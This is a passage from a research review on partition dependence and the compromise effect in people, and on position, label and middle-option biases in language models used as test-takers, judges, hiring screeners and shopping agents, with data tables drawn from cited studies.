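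Fox and Rottenstreich first demonstrated the effect in 2003 by changing only the wording of a question. Some people judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities: it will or it won't. Others judged the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which brings all seven days to mind. Across questions like these, 19 percent of answers to the first wording were exactly one-half, compared with 8 percent for the second. Answers that split the probability equally among all the possibilities, such as one-seventh, rose from 19 percent with the first wording to 49 percent with the second. In another study, people read part of a recommendation letter and then estimated a job candidate's chances. The median estimate was 40 percent with one wording and 23 percent with the other.

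In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated most of these studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the probability judgments, though it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent support for it in a study where people chose between bets. The evidence for the formula is therefore stronger for the probabilities people state than for the choices they make.

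Asking for a range does not solve the problem. In both studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training gave lower and upper bounds that also depended on the partition. Knowledge may help more. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found a similar tendency when people divided money or chose products from groups, but it was weaker among those with more relevant experience.

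The information view only partly explains partition dependence. Everyone knows that a week has seven days, so people learned nothing new about the weather from the second wording of the Sunday question. Fox and Clemen also concluded that respondents' guesses about what the researcher wanted could not fully explain their results, nor could ambiguous categories or the way a list brings neglected possibilities to mind. A survey's categories may reflect something its author knows, but people seem to shift their estimates toward an equal split even when the categories carry no such information.

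### Telling people that the options are random

A direct test would be to draw the options at random in front of the respondents, for example by having a computer pick three cameras from a catalog of several hundred, or three answer ranges from a long list. If people choose the middle because they think a knowledgeable person selected the options, they should stop favoring it when they see the options drawn at random. If the preference comes from comparing the options, for example through extremeness aversion, the random draw should make little difference.

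*Comparisons and Choice* (Cunningham, 2011) cites three studies, by Ariely and colleagues, Jahedi, and Mazar and colleagues, that randomized the options in a similar way and still found many of the familiar effects. This is evidence that inference doesn't explain everything, but the studies cover topics such as how earlier prices affect what people will pay. None shows whether the compromise effect survives when the options are drawn at random, and no one seems to have run that experiment yet.

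The nearest substitutes are Simonson and Tversky's second camera study and Simonson's battery test. All participants in each study had the same market information, and the compromise effect still appeared. A defender of the information view can reply that knowing the full range doesn't tell a buyer which products most people want, so the options on offer could still have been a hint. That reply is harder to make for the battery test, because the third battery was unavailable.

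Asking people how their tastes compare with other people's would also help separate the two views. In the suitcase example, heavy packers should choose the largest suitcase without hesitation if the information view is right, but under extremeness aversion they should still feel some pull toward the middle. A weaker effect among experts would not separate the views, because experts have less to learn from the options but are also more likely to have settled preferences already.

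Cunningham suggests a position between the two. Paying attention to the available options may be a good rule in most situations, because someone usually chose them for a reason, and people may keep following the rule even when they know the options are random. Optical illusions similarly persist after the viewer learns how they work. If this is right, a survey designer can't remove the influence of the answer ranges just by telling respondents that they are arbitrary.

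## The view that models respond to an option's place in the prompt

On the position view, a language model that gives a middle answer is usually responding to where the option appears in the prompt or to the letter printed beside it. The model would have picked a different option if that option had been in the same place, so its answer isn't a compromise, even if the option it picked happens to have middling attributes. The answer also isn't a guess based on the range of options, since reordering the options doesn't change their range.

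### Preferring a letter or a slot

A model answering a multiple-choice question usually has to produce a letter, and it may tend to produce some letters more than others whatever the question is. A model that rates three answers as equally good but leans slightly toward "B" will answer B every time at temperature 0, and if the letters run from A to C, B is also the middle answer. Another model might have no favorite letter but lean toward the second place in any list. The two tendencies work like bonuses added to an option's merit:

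score of an option = merit + letter bonus + slot bonus

When the labels always run A, B, C from the top, each label stays in the same position, so shuffling the answers' text can't separate a preference for a position from a preference for a label. A researcher has to reorder the labels as well, for example by listing the options as C, A, B.

The best-known work on the subject, by Zheng and colleagues in 2024, attributed the bias mainly to the option letters. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), they identified a built-in preference for certain label tokens as a primary cause, alongside position effects that varied by model and task. To estimate this preference, their method reorders the options on a small number of questions and splits each prediction into a part that follows the content and a part that stays with the label, according to *Bits or permutations?*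 (2026).

Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) describes a study in which Brucks and Toubia varied labels and order independently. They gave GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 a set of items, such as five countries, and asked which of two other sets was more similar to it. Over 5,447 prompts, the models chose the first-listed set 63 percent of the time and the set labeled B over the one labeled C 74 percent of the time. Both figures would be 50 percent without bias. These older models were therefore influenced by both order and label, and label had the larger effect.

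Results from newer models give more support to the view that position matters. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models the four answers to questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first answer 9.2 percent of the time with Latin letters as labels, 9.8 percent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 percent with digits. If the model had been avoiding the letter "A", changing the label should have made a difference. The labels did affect how often it chose the last answer, which ranged from 31 percent with digits to 48 percent with Cyrillic letters.

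Each of those sets of labels ran in its usual order, so the model could still have been avoiding whatever label normally comes first. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) addresses this by numbering a long list backward, so the earliest candidates had the highest numbers. With up to 160 candidates, most models favored the early part of the list, and the patterns were similar when the numbers were reversed.

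The position a model favors can also depend on the answer format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), changing which letter stood for which verdict made no difference, and order effects were mostly small. GPT-5-mini was the main exception. It favored the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in its own words, and the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no.

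### Multiple-choice tests

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* provides the most direct measure of how much position matters on a test. The researchers ran a standard 57-subject exam four times, putting every correct answer in the first slot, then the second, third and fourth. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst slots, in percentage points.

| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
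|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The smallest model did worst, but among the others, larger models didn't always do better. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when both answered immediately. A model that does well in English can do poorly in another language. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step, its gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

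Ovcharov's experiment can help show whether the favored slot is in the middle, which a gap in accuracy can't. The models couldn't see the question, so they had little to base their choices on except the wording and position of the answers. The next table shows how often some of the 19 models chose each slot across about 8,000 questions.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Middle two together |
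|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% | 88% |
| Ministral 8B | 2% | 25% | 45% | 29% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 32% | 29% | 26% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 7% |

Sixteen of the 19 models chose the two middle slots more than half the time, although the correct answer was there in slightly less than half of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a very strong preference for the middle, but most of the others look more like they were avoiding the first slot, which 14 of the models chose no more than 17 percent of the time. Some of them, like Sonnet 4.6, shifted most of those choices to the last slot. The answers appeared only once, in the exam's printed order, so their wording could account for part of the pattern.

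To rule out wording as the explanation for three of the models, Ovcharov put the correct answer in each of the four positions on a sample of 400 questions. Sonnet 4.6 chose it 12 percent of the time when it came first and 65 percent when it came last. GPT-5.6 chose it about half the time wherever it was, so position had almost no effect on its choices, and it was recognizing plausible law without seeing the question.

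Models rely less on an option's position when they can see the question, especially when they know the answer. Ok and colleagues asked 41 open models the same questions with the options rotated through every position, and counted a "flip" whenever the chosen option changed. More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of questions on which a model flipped. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities.

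A large share of middle answers can be misleading about how often a model's choice depends on the order of the options. If a model chooses the same option through a full rotation, its answers fall once on each letter, so only the questions where its choice changes, or flips, can make the letters uneven. Suppose one model flips on 20 percent of four-option questions and always answers B on those. B's overall share is then 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40 percent. Another model might flip on 60 percent of questions and answer B half the time on those, which also gives 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 percent. Both models answer B equally often, but the second model's choice depends on the order for three times as many questions.

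Ok and colleagues found that the letters that gained from flips were mostly those predicted by their estimate of the letter preference. This supports the idea that a stable bias decides close calls. It is weaker evidence that the bias is toward letters rather than positions, because A was always at the top of the list.

Several other studies find that position matters most when the options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias occurred mostly on pairs of options that the model valued about equally. *Bits or permutations?* describes Tamba's test of four commercial models, where position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. Above that range, the models got nearly everything right in any order. A model that shows no position bias on an easy exam may therefore show it on a question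 with no clear answer, such as which of three AI scenarios is most likely.

### Models as judges

When an LLM judge compares two responses, researchers can check for position bias by swapping their order. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits Shi and colleagues with two of the usual measures. Position consistency is how often the verdict stays the same after the swap, and preference fairness is how strongly the judge favors one position over the other. Shi and colleagues found that the bias depended on the task and was strongest when the responses were close in quality.

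The bias is much smaller in some newer judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the responses to 439 questions and counted how many verdicts changed, subtracting the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt twice. Swapping changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, and at most 6% for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

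These judges wrote a short explanation before their verdict, which may have made them less sensitive to position. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing anything. All eight showed position bias, and swapping the options changed up to 24 verdicts in 100. Two of them are built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five language models that hardly reacted to position. The difference could come from the missing explanation, the extra training or the different way of asking.

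Other recent judges still show a strong bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them it chose whichever response came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second response in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first on 21 of 29 questions. The same model can therefore lean in opposite directions on different tasks, and a correction measured on one task could worsen the bias on another.

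Comparisons of two responses have no middle position, and tests with more responses are rare. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had language models choose the best of several responses. In sets of four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the last response 44.6 percent of the time, and Nemotron chose the first 67.5 percent of the time. If position had no effect, each rate would be 25 percent.

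The judges never saw all four responses together, so these rates don't show that they dislike the middle. They compared every pair, always with the earlier-listed response first. The first response was therefore shown first in all three of its comparisons, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. Any bias toward the first or second position in a pair gives the largest advantage to one end of the list, so this kind of tournament makes an ordinary two-option bias look like a preference for an extreme.

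A judge that gives scores may also react to the order in which its instructions list the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), some judges favored the first score listed and others the last.

### Résumés and paint colors

*Fragile Preferences*, by Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, is the most detailed study of models choosing among three options shown together. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on picking the strongest job candidate from a set of résumés and the best paint color for a child's room. The résumés were for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and real estate agents.

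The researchers sorted the options into four quality tiers, called Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak for résumés and Ideal, Fair, Plain and Harsh for colors. They checked that each model usually preferred options from a higher tier to those from the next tier down, and then had it choose among options from the same tier in every possible order. Three colors can be arranged in six orders, and the researchers repeated each one 40 times at each temperature.

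With only two options, every model favored the first when the options were good and the second when they were poor. The models switched at different levels of quality.

| Model | Color tiers where it favored the first option | Résumé tiers where it favored the first option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Top two | Top one |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Top one | Top one |
| Llama 3 8B | Top three | Top two |

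With three options, the models again favored the first when quality was high and generally moved to later positions as quality fell, although Claude 3 Haiku did not follow this pattern consistently for colors. Two of the models sometimes moved to the middle position. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle color every time in the Plain tier, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83 percent of the time in the Harsh tier. GPT-4o-mini also favored the middle résumé in three of the four tiers. In the Fair color tier, however, Llama 3 8B chose the first and last colors equally often and never chose the middle one.

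Each color was in the middle in two of the six orders, so GPT-4o-mini's choice in the Plain tier did not depend on the color. This is a clear case of centrality bias and can't be a compromise effect.

It is less clear how common the bias is. The researchers chose options that were close enough for order to matter, and kept a set of three only if each option won in at least one order. Each color result also comes from a single set of three colors. At temperature 0, a model gives almost the same answer every time an order is repeated, so its 240 answers contain little more information than six. A model that chose the middle color in five of the six orders would have a rate of 83 percent. The résumé results are broader, since they cover four professions and many different names.

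Position also outweighed some features of the candidates. GPT-4o-mini chose the résumé in its favored position 93.6 percent of the time when both names were of the same gender, and 92.8 percent of the time when one was male and the other female. Claude 3 Haiku's position bias was weaker for résumés than for colors, largely because it favored certain names. It chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64 percent of 128 comparisons.

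The researchers suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard it learned in training, which would make good options look better and bad ones look worse when they come first. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why a model would choose the middle option of three.

All three models date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the three-option experiment on current ones. Other studies suggest that some other models also prefer the middle, but not all do. In *SCOPE* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose middle positions relatively often on five-option questions, while several other models favored the first. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models that can read images to choose at random from objects in a picture, and they most often favored the center, the right or the top. DeepSeek V4 Pro's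 choices on the judges' exam are the strongest sign that a recent model can prefer the middle, but the model couldn't see the questions. Order had little effect on the 2026 judges, which suggests that the original effects might be much weaker today, though those judges only compared pairs.

### Ties and overridden preferences

A model that always picks the first of two colors may have no preference between them and use the order only to break the tie, which does little harm. But it may also slightly prefer one color, with the order overriding that preference. *Fragile Preferences* distinguishes the two cases by asking the same question many times at different temperatures, with each option listed first in half of the trials.

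| Type of preference for b over a | Share choosing b at temperature 0 | Share choosing b at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | About 100% | More than 50% |
| Fragile | About 50% | More than 50% |
| None (indifferent) | About 50% | 50% |

A share of about 50 percent at temperature 0 means the model picked the same position each time, so each option won only when it was in that position.

The paper illustrates a fragile preference with made-up numbers. Suppose option a is worth 5 to the model, b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, a wins when it is first, by 5.2 to 5.1, and b wins when it is first, by 5.3 to 5. Over both orders, each option wins 50 percent of the time, so the average doesn't show the preference for b.

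Suppose temperature 1 adds a random amount, uniformly distributed between −0.4 and +0.4, to the first option's value. When a is first, it wins unless the random amount is below −0.1. Amounts above that span 0.5 out of a total range of 0.8, so a wins 62.5 percent of the time and b wins 37.5 percent. When b is first, it wins unless the random amount is below −0.3, which happens one time in eight, so b wins 87.5 percent of the time. Averaged over both orders, b wins (37.5 + 87.5) / 2 = 62.5 percent of the time, so the randomness reveals a preference for b that the position bonus had hidden.

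For colors, the model picked the same position at least 98 percent of the time at temperature 0 in all twelve combinations of model and tier, partly because the researchers had selected pairs in which neither color consistently won. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one color. In one résumé comparison, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. So at temperature 0, order sometimes made the models choose an option they otherwise chose less often.

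This conclusion assumes that being first helps both options equally. If being first helped b more than a, b would win more often at temperature 1 even if the model were otherwise indifferent. The definitions also apply only to pairs, so they don't settle whether GPT-4o-mini was breaking a tie or overriding a preference when it chose the middle of three colors.

### Whether people favor the middle position too

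Psychologists had reported centrality bias in people decades before *Fragile Preferences* described it as previously undocumented in either people or machines. In *Choices from Identical Options* (1995), Christenfeld checked supermarket shelves to see which rows of identical products shoppers had taken items from. When a product filled four rows, 71 percent of purchases came from the middle two. People also avoided the ends when they chose a bathroom stall or marked a box on a questionnaire.

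The closest parallel to the three-color test is Shaw et al.'s *Centrality preferences in choices among similar options* (2000), in which 68 percent of people took the middle item when offered three highlighters or three copies of a survey, and 71 percent chose the middle of three chairs. Valenzuela and Raghubir named this tendency the center-stage effect in *Position-based beliefs* (2009) and studied it in five experiments on product displays. In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel found that people writing or answering isolated multiple-choice questions also favor middle positions over the ends, by as much as three or four to one.

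A narrower version of the claim might still be true. Many of these studies used identical or very similar objects, whereas the models read descriptions of different ones, and nobody seems to have reported that people move from the first option to later ones as quality falls. But people may not be entirely different from models in this respect, because in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, Rodway, Schepman and Thoma cite evidence that the human preference for the middle depends on whether the items are pleasant or unpleasant.

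The human effect also varies widely. The Psychologist describes experiments in which people chose the central item of five about 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, repeated the supermarket study in Japan. When a product filled three rows, 34 percent of purchases came from the middle and 36 percent from the right, whereas Christenfeld had found 52 percent in the middle. They suspect most shoppers reach with their right hand. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop with four rows, people using their right hand took 62 percent of items from the rightmost row, and people using their left hand took 63 percent from the leftmost row.

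In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, Bar-Hillel (2019) attributes some of this variation to how people take in the options. Identical boxes on a shelf need no reading, and the middle ones get more attention and are easier to reach. Menus have to be read item by item, and diners in experiments slightly favored dishes at the beginning or end. Multiple-choice tests also need reading, but Bar-Hillel attributes their middle bias to strategy. Question writers avoid putting correct answers at the ends, which seem like poor hiding places, and guessers likewise look for them in the middle.

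A language model reads a list of colors as text, so by this reasoning it should choose from the list as a diner chooses from a menu. Llama 3 8B's choices in the Fair tier fit that pattern, but GPT-4o-mini's tendency to choose the middle option does not. In principle, GPT-4o-mini could have learned the test-taker's habit of choosing middle answers from the many quizzes in its training data, although models presumably trained on similar text favor very different positions.

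*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) includes a task in which most language models showed little position bias and humans showed more.

Models may make choices similar to people's for different reasons. Valenzuela and Raghubir found that shoppers choose central products because they believe these are the most popular. This is a version of the information view, with the layout of the display as the hint. The effect weakened when the layout carried no useful information and when shoppers thought about their own tastes. If models were making a similar inference, telling them that the order is random should also weaken their bias. *GYROval* (2026) reports that this instruction does not eliminate the bias, and Brucks and Toubia found that telling models to ignore the order made no significant difference. The results so far look more like a habit than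 an inference, but those models mostly favored the first option, and the same test has yet to be done on a model that favors the middle.

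## Do language models prefer intermediate options when order is controlled?

Some models favor the middle of a list, but it is less clear whether models also favor an option because its attributes fall between those of the other options. One study that used every listing order reports signs of this preference, called the compromise effect, in a 2023 version of GPT-4. Another study, which used newly written products, found no such effect in models imitating particular people. Nobody seems to have published a full test on a current model.

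### What a clean test needs

To test for this preference, a researcher has to offer a model the same two options with and without a third, choosing the third so that one of the original two becomes intermediate on the attributes that matter. The model should see every listing order, two for the pair and six for the set of three. The options should also be new, because textbooks and papers have described the classic camera and calculator experiments for decades, and a model that recognizes one may repeat the published result.

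Averaging over every order removes most of the influence of position, but some can remain. In the earlier example of a fragile preference, option M is worth 5.1 and option L is worth 5, but each wins half the time because whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. If we add a higher option H, worth 4.9, and the longer list shrinks the bonus to 0.05, M wins in all six orders. Its share relative to L rises from 50 to 100 percent, even though the model gives no weight to M being the middle option.

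A second version of the experiment can expose this problem by replacing H with an option on the other side of L, which makes L the intermediate option. A compromise effect should then help L against M, but in the example M would keep winning.

### Signs of the effect in hiring decisions

The best evidence for a compromise effect comes from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024). They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair, experienced recruiter and hire for six jobs, including nurse, welder and software developer. Each job required two qualifications, which the prompt described as equally important. In the nursing example, one candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and another had the reverse.

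The researchers then added a third candidate, tried every combination of values for that candidate's two qualifications, and presented the three candidates in all six orders. They could get GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly, but estimated GPT-4's from 100 answers per order at temperature 1.

When the third candidate had 1 year of one qualification and 8 of the other, the candidate with 3 and 6 fell between the other two. Valkanova and Yordanov report "strong indications" that this raised the middle candidate's chances with GPT-4, and weaker indications with GPT-3.5. They measured the candidate's share of all choices, so a rise is the strong form of the effect, which violates regularity.

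This result is more informative because all three candidates have nine years of experience in total, so a recruiter who added up the years would have no reason to prefer any of them. The original two also have the same split of years between the two areas, but reversed, so they are equally balanced. Adding the third candidate changed which of them was in the middle but left their balance the same.

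However, the study was designed to test the attraction effect, and the compromise effect was a side finding. The compromise results appear only as shading on a map of the third candidate's possible qualifications, without an effect size or a significance test. The study also covers only two models, both now several generations old. Both had a strong order bias, which averaging over the six orders may not fully remove.

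*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports a compromise effect in several GPT models. It also reports an attraction effect, in which adding a worse version of an option draws choosers toward that option, the opposite repulsion effect, and a similarity effect, in which a new option takes support mainly from the option it most resembles. The added options also influenced the models when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot.

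The similarity and compromise effects have opposite effects on the middle option. A new high-end camera is more like the middle camera than like the cheapest one, so a similarity effect would make the middle camera less attractive and a compromise effect would make it more attractive. A model can show both only if they occur with different added options or differ in size. Xie and colleagues' paper is a one-page conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, trial counts or details of how they handled option order, so it adds little to the evidence from hiring.

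### Models that imitate particular people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared 501 people with their "digital twins". Each twin was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and asked to answer new ones as that person. Each person and twin made three imaginary purchases. One was a choice between two products. The other two each added a third product, designed in one case to produce an attraction effect and in the other a compromise effect. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described in text by price and quality. The researchers wrote the descriptions for this study, so the model could not have seen them in training.

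The table shows how the third product affected the odds of choosing the target, the product it was supposed to help. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no change.

| Effect tested | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

People showed an attraction effect but no clear compromise effect. The twins showed no attraction effect and chose the intermediate product significantly less often when there were three products.

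The analysis doesn't show that the twins avoid the middle, because it tests whether the target's share of all choices rose, and a third product worth buying will normally take some customers from the target. Suppose a twin population splits 90 to 10 between the target and its rival, and the new product takes 20 percent of choices, drawn proportionally from both. The target's share falls to 72 percent, but its share relative to the rival is still 90 percent. The same analysis could also miss an ordinary compromise effect in people, such as the one in Simonson and Tversky's camera study.

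The twins also chose the target far more often than people did across all the purchases, which left less room for an increase. The researchers varied the order of the three purchases but don't report varying the order of the products within each one, so a preference for a certain position in the list could have influenced the twins' answers.

The attraction result is easier to interpret, because hardly anyone should buy a product that is plainly worse than another. The twins did not reproduce the attraction effect found in the people they were imitating. They still predicted individual choices better than chance, matching their person on 55 percent of the compromise purchases, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

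An exploratory analysis found a compromise effect among the people who took longest to respond, which fits Guo's finding that the effect grows with deliberation. It also suggests that inattentive respondents may explain some of the missing effect, and that using an online sample as the human benchmark for a model can understate the compromise effect in people.

### What other added options do to a model's choice

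Evidence of an attraction effect in models is more common. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) used pairs of products that traded off price against quality, then added a third product that was worse than one of the pair on both. According to Valkanova and Yordanov, it found an attraction effect. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), simulated travelers chose between highways with tolls. Few took an inferior third road, but when it was available, more travelers chose the road it was inferior to.

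In the hiring study, adding a candidate dominated by the target raised the target's chances in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared only when the added candidate had the same degree as the target. With GPT-3.5, the added candidate helped the target only when the two had the same gender, an irrelevant detail. A warning that explained the attraction effect, gave an example and advised how to avoid it made no significant difference on average. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect in two jobs and slightly increased it in the others.

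An attraction effect doesn't imply a compromise effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves this for a chooser that ranks the options on each attribute and adds up the ranks. A simple version gives an option one point for every rival it beats on each attribute. If A has better quality and B has a better price, each scores 1. Adding D, which is worse than A on both attributes but has better quality than B, raises A's score to 3 and B's to 2, which is an attraction effect.

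| Option | Rivals beaten on quality | Rivals beaten on price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A moves ahead, which is an attraction effect. But with L, M and H, the middle option beats one rival on each attribute, while each extreme beats two rivals on one attribute and none on the other. All three score 2, so the middle option has no advantage. A model that scored options this way could show every attraction effect described above without ever favoring a compromise.

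In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how adding an option changes the choices of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. In 299,463 calls, Jev sorted messages to banks and digital assistants by what the customer wanted, and news stories by topic. The researchers compared the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one before and after adding another label. They used every order of the labels and ran each set twice to subtract random variation between identical calls.

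Every kind of added label shifted the odds, including unrelated ones that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. The typical shift would turn an even split between two labels into one between 55–45 and 63–37. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer (a similarity effect), and the data ruled out an attraction effect. Such a label had almost twice the effect when it came first as when it came last, so testing only one order can overstate or understate an added option's effect.

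Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two small models. The odds barely changed in Kev-4B, which scores each option separately. They shifted more than in Jev when a version of Qwen3.5-4B received all the options in one prompt. A compromise effect also requires a model to process the options together, or at least to have information about the others.

These labels have a right answer and don't trade one advantage for another, so none of them is a compromise. No study has yet controlled order this carefully while using options that include a real middle.

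| Study | One option becomes intermediate | Every listing order | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valkanova and Yordanov | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the models tested |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rajput and colleagues | No | Yes | No, public datasets |

### Shopping agents and reasoning

Shops often sell basic, standard and premium versions of a product, so a model that shops for a user will regularly face three price tiers. No published study seems to have offered such a model two tiers and then three. There is also no direct evidence on whether reasoning before answering strengthens or weakens a compromise effect, but several studies have tested how reasoning changes a model's response to other features of a choice.

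In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran 140,000 trials in which 12 models chose between a standard and a premium product, presented in both orders. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat and others as a practical necessity. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt encouraged indulgence. They also tested four Qwen 3 models in a mode that had the models reason before answering. Reasoning did not reduce the prompt's influence in any of the four, and significantly increased it in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

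Testing for a compromise effect would require little change to their materials. They created five versions of each of 100 products, rising in price and quality, but showed the models only neighboring pairs. Adding the next version up or down would make one of the original pair the middle option.

More reasoning can make a model less susceptible to one kind of nudge but more susceptible to another. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, running on six recent models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, buy groceries from a simulated online shop. With reasoning set to high, preselected products influenced the agents less, but information about what other people chose influenced them more. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) found that most models were more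 easily influenced than people on a different task. People accepted a preselected option 88 percent of the time, while several models always did. More thinking effort could reduce this sensitivity in the newest reasoning models.

A compromise effect might behave more like the influence of other people's choices than like a default. A default lets a model avoid deciding, so a model that works through the options needs it less. But a compromise effect depends on comparing options, and in people it grows with deliberation. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that a reasoning model will be free of the effect.

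Reasoning can also make the effect harder to measure. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asking four small models to explain their reasoning first greatly increased the estimated position bias in three of them and reversed its direction in the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Other research found almost no position bias in models that reason at length, so these results may not apply to larger reasoning models. Experiments that compare a model with and without reasoning should still use every option order in both conditions.

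Some shopping agents may have little tendency to compromise because they don't weigh attributes against each other. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, mostly to see how ratings, prices, order and persuasive messages affected purchases. The largest shifts in the agents' choices exceeded 90 percentage points, compared with shifts of 4 to 10 points for humans. Ratings nearly determined the agents' choices, and price mattered much more when ratings were equal. An agent that picks the best-rated product and uses price only to break ties will choose an extreme whenever quality rises with price, because the middle product is never the best on any single attribute.

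### Imitation, a rule about balance, or leftover order effects

A language model that favors the intermediate option may have learned this preference from human writing. Shoppers describe the mid-range product as a sensible choice, and marketing textbooks explain that customers prefer it. If the preference does come from human writing, it should already appear in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

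*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) made this kind of comparison with a much simpler task, picking a number from a range. When the range was 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 in 13 of 16 tests of base models and in 30 of 33 tests of instruction-tuned ones. Both kinds of model clearly avoided the ends of the range, so something resembling extremeness aversion exists before instruction tuning. An established account of human number choice holds that people avoid the midpoint, but the models mostly didn't, so they are not simply copying what people do in this task. Numbers have no price or quality, so this result is weak evidence about trade-offs.

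The digital twins did not reproduce people's attraction effect with unfamiliar products, which is evidence against faithful imitation. A model might reproduce such effects only when it recognizes a textbook example. Running the same model on the original camera study and on a newly invented equivalent would test this.

Models may instead have learned that balanced options are safer. Training that rewards cautious, defensible answers could teach them this. If so, a model should prefer the more balanced option even in a pair, and adding an extreme option shouldn't change how it ranks the first two. The hiring result is hard to explain this way, since the two original candidates were equally balanced and the advantage came from adding a third.

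Models don't prefer moderation in every domain. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models compare people who had each done two things. All ten ranked a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues, even though the acts, rated separately, had almost the same total. The average gap was 35 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means the higher-ranked person would win about 55 percent of direct comparisons. But when the people compared had behaved worse overall, the models ranked a person with two minor wrongs above a person with one extreme wrong and one minor virtue. A rule that gives extra weight to extreme acts, good or bad, fits these results better than a general preference for balance.

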